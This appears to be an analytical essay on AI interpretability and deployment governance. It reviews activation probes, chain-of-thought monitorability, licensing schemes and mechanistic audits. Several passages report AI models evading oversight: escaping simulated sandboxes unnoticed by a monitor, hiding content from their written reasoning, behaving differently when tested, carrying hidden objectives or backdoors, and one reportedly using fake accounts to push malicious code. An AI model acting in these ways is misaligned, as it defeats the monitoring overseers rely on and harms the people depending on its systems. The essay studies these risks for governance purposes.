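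Newer models did better in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Reliably measuring that awareness and its effects could settle the question, which matters to customers deciding whether to give the newer models more access.

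### Written reasoning as a weakening check

Laboratories and deployers often monitor agents by having another model read the agents' actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

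*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the more it can do that a reader of its written reasoning won't see. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

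AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

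Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) makes this forecast and reports that models which predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down.

A deployer can respond by limiting an agent's permissions and checking its results. Several providers also hide much of a model's reasoning, so the deployer may never have been able to check it in full. The obvious replacement is for the provider to read the model's activations.

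### Probes that providers run in production

Providers have begun to use interpretability in their own checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its internal use of models. The next layers are a model that reviews the activity, then automated investigations, and finally people. This order makes sense because a probe needs little enough compute to run all the time, while a second model is slower and needs more.

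In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe such a probe, which they built at Reflection AI for the company's model Beam. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so it can classify a harmless-looking step as harmful based on earlier ones. It has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

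The probe learned from more than a million labelled chunks of long agent sessions. Language models split the sessions so that each chunk had one request, action or explanation, then labelled each chunk as harmful or safe. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it therefore get different labels. The results below use a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set.

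| | Probe | Text monitor (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1 per cent | 72.7 per cent |

Running the probe on an extra chip reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 per cent with 64 users at once. In a replay of recorded attacks by Gray Swan, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, if every attack flagged by the end of the model's response counts as blocked. This is impressive for such a small classifier. But language models labelled both the training and test data, so the 93.1 per cent figure measures agreement with those labels. The attackers in the replay also couldn't adapt to the probe.

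Such probes can protect a deployer, for instance when a stranger tries to use its customer chatbot for hacking, but they don't show the deployer where the model works or how often it is wrong. They can also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a company that tests clients' security runs 10,000 legitimate sessions a month. Its work looks a lot like hacking, as do the harmless sessions that Alfano and colleagues chose to set the threshold. If the probe flagged 5 per cent of the company's sessions, it would cause 500 interruptions a month. The company would want to know this rate before it signed a contract, and the rate across all customers would greatly understate it.

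### Who can act on the results

The results differ a lot in who can use them.

| Result | Use so far | What a deployer could receive |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed a laboratory's work** | | |
| Probes can detect misuse cheaply | Google and OpenAI run probes | The rate of false alarms for its kind of work |
| Sparse autoencoders did worse than probes | Google DeepMind changed its research priorities | Nothing |
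| **Could become a warning or a score** | | |
| Test awareness affects choices | Anthropic reports how often | A rate of misbehaviour corrected for awareness |
| Familiar names can suppress "can't answer" | Research only | A warning, or a score for each answer |
| A model's account of its reasoning can be wrong | Research only | A warning in the instructions |
| **No use outside the laboratory yet** | | |
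| Graphs of single prompts | Research only | Nothing for routine decisions |
| Signs of doubt in Mythos 5 | Weak support for Anthropic's assessment | Nothing |

Interpretability has most clearly affected how providers run their models, while its effect on training and release is harder to see. Measurements of test awareness affect how much Anthropic trusts its own tests, but the company released Mythos 5.2 even though it had the highest measured test awareness of the four models. To find the cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the behaviour of models and training runs, and found that more alignment training reduced the problem.

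Scores for likely errors would help deployers most. A provider that already runs probes could add one for invented facts. Providers have good reason to keep misuse scores secret, because an attacker could reword a request until the score fell. That reason doesn't apply to a score for invented facts, since a customer who wants correct answers gains nothing by manipulating it.

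## Rival proposals for what should justify a deployment

AI laboratories use interpretability in some of their own checks, but neither the US labels nor the EU's instructions for use clearly require it. Some researchers want evidence of how a model works before anyone relies on it for diagnoses, loans or legal advice. Others think a hospital can test, supervise and withdraw a tool without knowing how it works.

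### A licence for each use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that each use of a model should be licensed separately. A hospital with permission to use a model for triage, for example, would need separate permission to use it for diagnosis. Their main reason is that models' abilities are uneven, and they cite the consultants who did worse on one business case with GPT-4. They accept that knowledge of the mechanism is useful evidence, but they use "open-box fallacy" to mean the demand that this knowledge should decide whether a deployment goes ahead.

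Verification Coverage is a proposed report that scores six components of a deployment, giving each a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and a 0 otherwise. The table applies this scoring to an invented triage tool.

| Component | Question | The hospital's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised use? | 98 per cent of messages come from adults writing in English, as authorised | 1 |
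| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A nurse can compare any result with the message | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and drift after release? | Nobody rereads the messages that the tool didn't flag | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named person or body responsible? | The chief medical officer | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Patients can ask for a review and get an answer in two days | 1 |
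| Revocation readiness | Are there agreed triggers for withdrawing the tool? | The hospital suspends it after two missed emergencies in a month | 1 |

The lowest score decides:

VC = min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0.

The hospital therefore can't use the tool, even though its average score is 5/6, or 0.83. The average is misleading because one missing component can make another worthless. The hospital has promised to suspend the tool after two missed emergencies, but it may never learn of them if nobody rereads the unflagged messages.

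Full marks would be little evidence that the tool works, because none of the six components sets a minimum accuracy. A well-organised hospital could score 1 on every component with the best-balanced tool in the Medicaid test, which missed about four in ten hazards. Konrad and colleagues intend the report to accompany capability scores, and they say that passing only permits an institution to consider the deployment. The hospital would also need a minimum such as the 80 per cent that the Medicaid researchers set. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "sufficiently documented", since a hospital that rereads 20 messages a year and one that rereads 2,000 could both claim to monitor their tools.

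The rule would also be very demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues rate how well existing rules, mostly American, cover each component in five fields.

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | high | high | low | high | medium | medium |
| Credit | high | medium | low | high | high | medium |
| Employment | high | medium | medium | medium | medium | low |
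| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | medium | medium | high | medium | low | medium |
| Criminal justice | medium | low | low | high | low | low |

Every field has at least one "low" rating, so if "low" counted as 0, no deployment that only followed the existing rules would qualify. Individual deployers can do more than the rules require, as Mass General Brigham did when it ran the sepsis alert silently for five months. But counting "low" as 0 would probably stop many tools already in use, and some of them may be better than the methods people would go back to.

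### Older arguments that results are enough

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Confidence in a mechanism has also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

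Some philosophers conclude that hospitals should choose the model with the best test results, and that patients could die if hospitals prefer a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) oppose this view and defend the value of interpretability in medicine in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One reason to agree with them is that patients' outcomes depend on how clinicians use a model's outputs, as well as on its accuracy in tests. A clinician who can't see what a score is based on may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

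Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people often want interpretability in order to justify a decision or avoid discrimination, and that there may be other ways to do so. An employer who worries that a CV tool discriminates can compare its results for equally qualified applicants from different groups. Krishnan argues that people overlook such solutions when they treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself. US credit law already works this way to some extent, because lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons however complex their algorithm is.

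In a well-known case that seems to favor interpretable models, a careful definition of the outcome would also have revealed the danger. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because they had died less often, but they had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The researchers preferred a simpler model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. But the problem was also clear from the outcome, since the model predicted death given the usual treatment and the hospital needed to know the risk without it. As with the sepsis alert, a short statement of what the developers had predicted would have helped a great deal.

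### The case for looking inside

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that regulators demand verifiable guarantees of safety. It holds that behavioural tests alone can't provide them and sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's mechanism. In a hospital, the process would go roughly like this:

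1. Physicians define a safety property, for example that the tool flags every message describing a stroke.
2. Technical auditors find the circuits in the model that are responsible, and validate them.
3. The auditors translate their explanation into terms that physicians use, and estimate how much of the model's behaviour it covers.
4. If someone corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check its side effects.

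According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't find circuits automatically in large models, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into a field's own concepts with known coverage. By the paper's standard, nobody can carry out such an audit today.

Coverage is the harder of these to get right. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what the tool does with 9,800 of 10,000 messages, a coverage of 98 per cent. If the tool makes 100 dangerous mistakes, all of them could be among the 200 messages that the explanation doesn't cover. This is likely, because unusual messages are harder to explain and easier to get wrong. A hospital would need to know how many of the dangerous cases the explanation covers, and it can't measure that without first finding those cases.

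*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research programme with similar steps. Its sensible criterion for an explanation is whether an expert can use it to spot a mistake. In one example, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and a model suggests a lung infection. A second system reports that the model's features for lung infection were strongly active, that those for air travel and jet lag were inactive, and that the model therefore neglected a more probable diagnosis. It also offers to steer the model in future.

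The explanation might be perfectly faithful, but the correction would be dangerous. Jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. Barez also wants experts' corrections to change the model permanently, so a mistaken one could affect later patients unless the programme's checks for side effects caught it. Those checks would have to compare the model's answers with what was wrong with patients, which is behavioural evidence.

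Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that most explanation methods divide a model into pieces and don't show how it works as a whole, although safety requires knowing this. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want auditors, certifiers and insurers to use evidence about mechanisms. For example, an insurer could examine how robust a model's safety-critical circuits are before setting a premium. Sengupta and colleagues admit that the methods are laborious and don't yet scale to frontier models. They also warn of "explanation theater", convincing explanations of a model that fail under scrutiny. An insurer that relied on such an explanation to set a premium would be worse off than one that only counted the model's errors.

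The best-known appeal for this research is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2025). He argues that people can't reliably predict or prevent harmful behaviour in systems they don't understand, and hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI. Training might produce a model that deceives people, and this is hard to prove or rule out partly because nobody can detect deceitful thoughts inside the model. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 (Ben's Bites, *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*). That date is weeks away, and in September Anthropic described its own internal readings of Mythos 5 as inconclusive.

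### Which claims need evidence about the mechanism

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the most careful argument on this side because they limit it to certain claims. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. A model that hides its objective during every test produces the same results as a model without one, so more such tests cannot distinguish the two.

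That logic is sound, but it matters less to a deployer than it first appears. A hospital cares what the tool does with its patients' messages, so it would have no reason to mind a hidden objective that never affected how the tool handled them. The danger is an objective that has no effect in tests but changes the tool's behavior once it is in use.

Seth and Sankarapu's claim about the law is weaker. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and concluded that governments increasingly require evidence on matters such as hidden objectives. But they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text, and they distinguish what a provider must do to comply from what an outsider could verify. A provider can often comply by documenting its own tests, so the laws may require less than Seth and Sankarapu conclude.

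### What the comparison with surgeons leaves out

Konrad and colleagues point out that societies rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, rather than inspecting a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. They compare the institutions and don't claim that a model resembles a person. But these institutions work partly because surgeons are people, and models differ from people in relevant ways.

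An examiner can judge a surgeon from a sample of operations, because someone who can do a difficult procedure can usually do the simpler ones too. Konrad and colleagues argue for a separate licence for each use because models perform unevenly, but models are also uneven within a single use. On triage, for example, the same models did far worse on real messages than on scripted ones. An examiner therefore has to test a model on a large sample of the actual work.

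A surgeon's skills also change slowly, while a provider can replace a model overnight. Konrad and colleagues themselves mention the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. A licence for a model would have to specify the exact version and lapse when the version changed. Their scheme could include such a rule, but none of its six components requires it.

Copies of a model also share their faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each rely on their own triage nurse, and each nurse has a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous blind spot. About 50 hospitals will have the problem, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If the hospitals instead all use one model with a 5 per cent chance of the same blind spot, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. A second opinion from another hospital won't help, because it comes from the same model.

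A fault shared by many hospitals is easier to find and fix if they pool their records. If 1,000 hospitals each had three puzzling misses, those misses would look like bad luck at any one hospital, but the combined 3,000 would show a pattern. Verification Coverage scores each deployment separately, so every hospital could get full marks without pooling its records. Konrad and colleagues could fix this with a small change, by making shared failure reports part of the monitoring component.

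The comparison is weakest where a model detects that it is being tested. Surgeons may also take more care when an examiner is watching, but examiners have long experience of how people behave unobserved. Konrad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They propose using a wider range of evaluators, which helps with many problems, but not if the model detects all their tests. Monitoring real work is a better answer, though it finds misbehaviour only after it has happened.

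In some respects, AI models are more like drugs than surgeons. Millions of people take identical copies of a drug, often without anyone knowing exactly how it works, and regulators rely on trials and then on reports of side effects. A pinned model version is similar, which supports Konrad and colleagues on ordinary errors, such as a triage tool that misreads slang. But the comparison doesn't help with a model that recognises a trial and behaves differently in it, because a drug can't do that.

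### Whether any mechanistic finding supports a guarantee

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people will ever be able to explain a large model briefly. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a model could be compressed that much, one could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation can capture the general pattern but leaves out the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

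They also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output, barely changed in one test when researchers set layers of the model to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts of the model they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

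The argument about size is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee for the whole model, but a deployer can still use an explanation of a single failure. For example, familiar names can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" response. That finding fits in a sentence, and a law firm can use it to decide what to test. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour some work on internals, specifically the study of patterns of activity across many neurons, which is close to what probes do.

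The best results for probes are impressive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. To see what such a check could contribute, suppose that one in ten models of some kind has a hidden objective. A check catches a share s of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The chance that a model that passes still has a hidden objective is

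0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × 0.99).

| Check (invented figures) | Share caught, s | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test that such models usually recognise | 10 per cent | 9.2 per cent |
| Probe, if the objective is unlike those in its training data | 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Probe, if the objective is like those in its training data | 95 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

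Under the most favourable assumption, the probe reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. That would be very valuable evidence, though not a guarantee. But researchers can measure s only on deception they already know about, often because they set it up themselves. Nobody knows which row applies to an objective that arose by accident in a frontier model.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite a game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did much better than a team with neither, so the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that auditors can examine a model far more thoroughly with access to its internals and to documents about its development than by testing outputs alone. Auditors can benefit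 from this access without having to explain the model.

Full access to a model has limits too. The forum post *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* describes a 2022 theoretical result by Goldwasser and colleagues. They argue that for some simple kinds of model, nobody can detect a well-hidden backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even with full access. This doesn't prove the same for language models, but it does mean that deployers can't assume a clean inspection rules out a backdoor.

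Even researchers who want more interpretability don't yet offer a guarantee that a model is safe. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) believe that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for. But they say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is "largely unsolved", even when its weights are public. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, takes a similar view that findings about the parts of a model that produce a refusal can suggest new tests but don't certify that the model is safe.

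Orgad and colleagues think the field would have more effect if researchers judged their work by the decisions it makes possible. They count an insight as actionable if it leads someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. They also think researchers should compare their methods with ordinary alternatives, such as a better prompt, and not only with other interpretability methods. This is a good standard, but the field does not yet consistently meet it. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

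Orgad and colleagues see the most promise for deployers in signals that predict errors, which let a system pass doubtful answers to a person. They would measure success by whether people make better decisions with the signal. A hospital could run that test itself by giving the signal to half of its nurses and comparing how many emergencies each group misses.

### A trial of evidence about mechanisms

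Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial to find out what such evidence is worth. A provider would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with ordinary refusal rates and three other kinds of evidence, which an independent verifier would try to reproduce on secure hardware.

| Evidence | Minimum result |
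|---|---|
| A probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| An experiment that disables parts of the model to find those that produce refusals | A drop in refusals of 1.5 standard deviations |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit is stronger afterwards |

The verifier would have a fixed budget of computing time and would publish the result even if the attempt failed. The proposal is well designed in many ways, especially because an independent body would set the minimums and the provider couldn't negotiate them down. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of evidence is not feasible for the largest models.

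A high AUROC would prove little by itself. The triage probe would have met the minimum AUROC even though the model itself often missed hazards. Seth and Sankarapu therefore require all three kinds of evidence. They also worry that a provider could train a model to contain a circuit that looks convenient but plays no real part in the model's behavior.

The choice of claim is a bigger problem. The trial accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, and behavioural tests can measure whether a model refuses a request. Seth and Sankarapu say that ruling out hidden objectives requires evidence about mechanisms, but a claim about refusals doesn't rule them out. The trial could still show whether the methods give the same answer twice, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on them for harder questions.

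### Rare failures, hidden failures and the burden of proof

Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. They call such evidence necessary where nothing else is reliable, but insufficient as a general condition for deployment. Seth and Sankarapu call it necessary but not yet sufficient for the most serious claims. The two sides nearly agree on what the evidence can show today.

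Konrad and colleagues weaken their case with a poor argument. They cite the gap of 53 percentage points in the triage experiment to show that understanding a model doesn't give control over it. That figure has problems, and deciding whether to deploy a model doesn't require control over it anyway. A provider that reliably detected a hidden objective but couldn't remove it could choose not to release the model.

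The disagreement is mostly about failures that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. One kind is the rare failure, which testers would find if they ran enough tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. A bank could do this for a calculation that software can check, but no hospital can have physicians label 300,000 messages. Knowledge of the mechanism could help by showing testers where to look. They would still have no guarantee, but a few hundred well-chosen cases could reveal as much as many thousands of ordinary ones.

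More tests of the same kind don't help find a hidden failure, and it matters who has the burden of proof. If providers had to prove that a model has no hidden objective, nobody could release a capable model, because no accepted method for such a proof exists. Putting the burden on critics instead could mean that people discover a hidden objective only when it causes harm.

Konrad and colleagues place the main burden on whoever deploys the model. That is reasonable for monitoring, appeals and withdrawal, which a hospital controls, but it makes little sense for hidden objectives, because a hospital that rents a model can't inspect it. Seth and Sankarapu want providers to supply the evidence, but only voluntarily for now. If their trial fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims instead of accepting weak evidence for broad ones. They would revise their position if, within two or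 three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release.

The burden of proof for deploying a model should probably depend on how much damage the model could do before anyone stopped it. A hidden objective could do little harm through a triage tool that can only flag messages, so a hospital that tests and monitors the tool has good grounds to use it. An agent that makes payments for a bank could do more harm, but the bank can limit it. If separate software blocks payments above a total of £10,000 a day, the bank knows the most it can lose in a day through payments, whatever the model's objectives. This is closer to a guarantee than anything tests or interpretability currently offer.

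Such limits work only if the model can't get around them. Models have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, so a bank can't assume the limits will hold for the most capable models. The provider of such a model should have to show more than good test results, since it can examine the model's internals and most of its customers can't.
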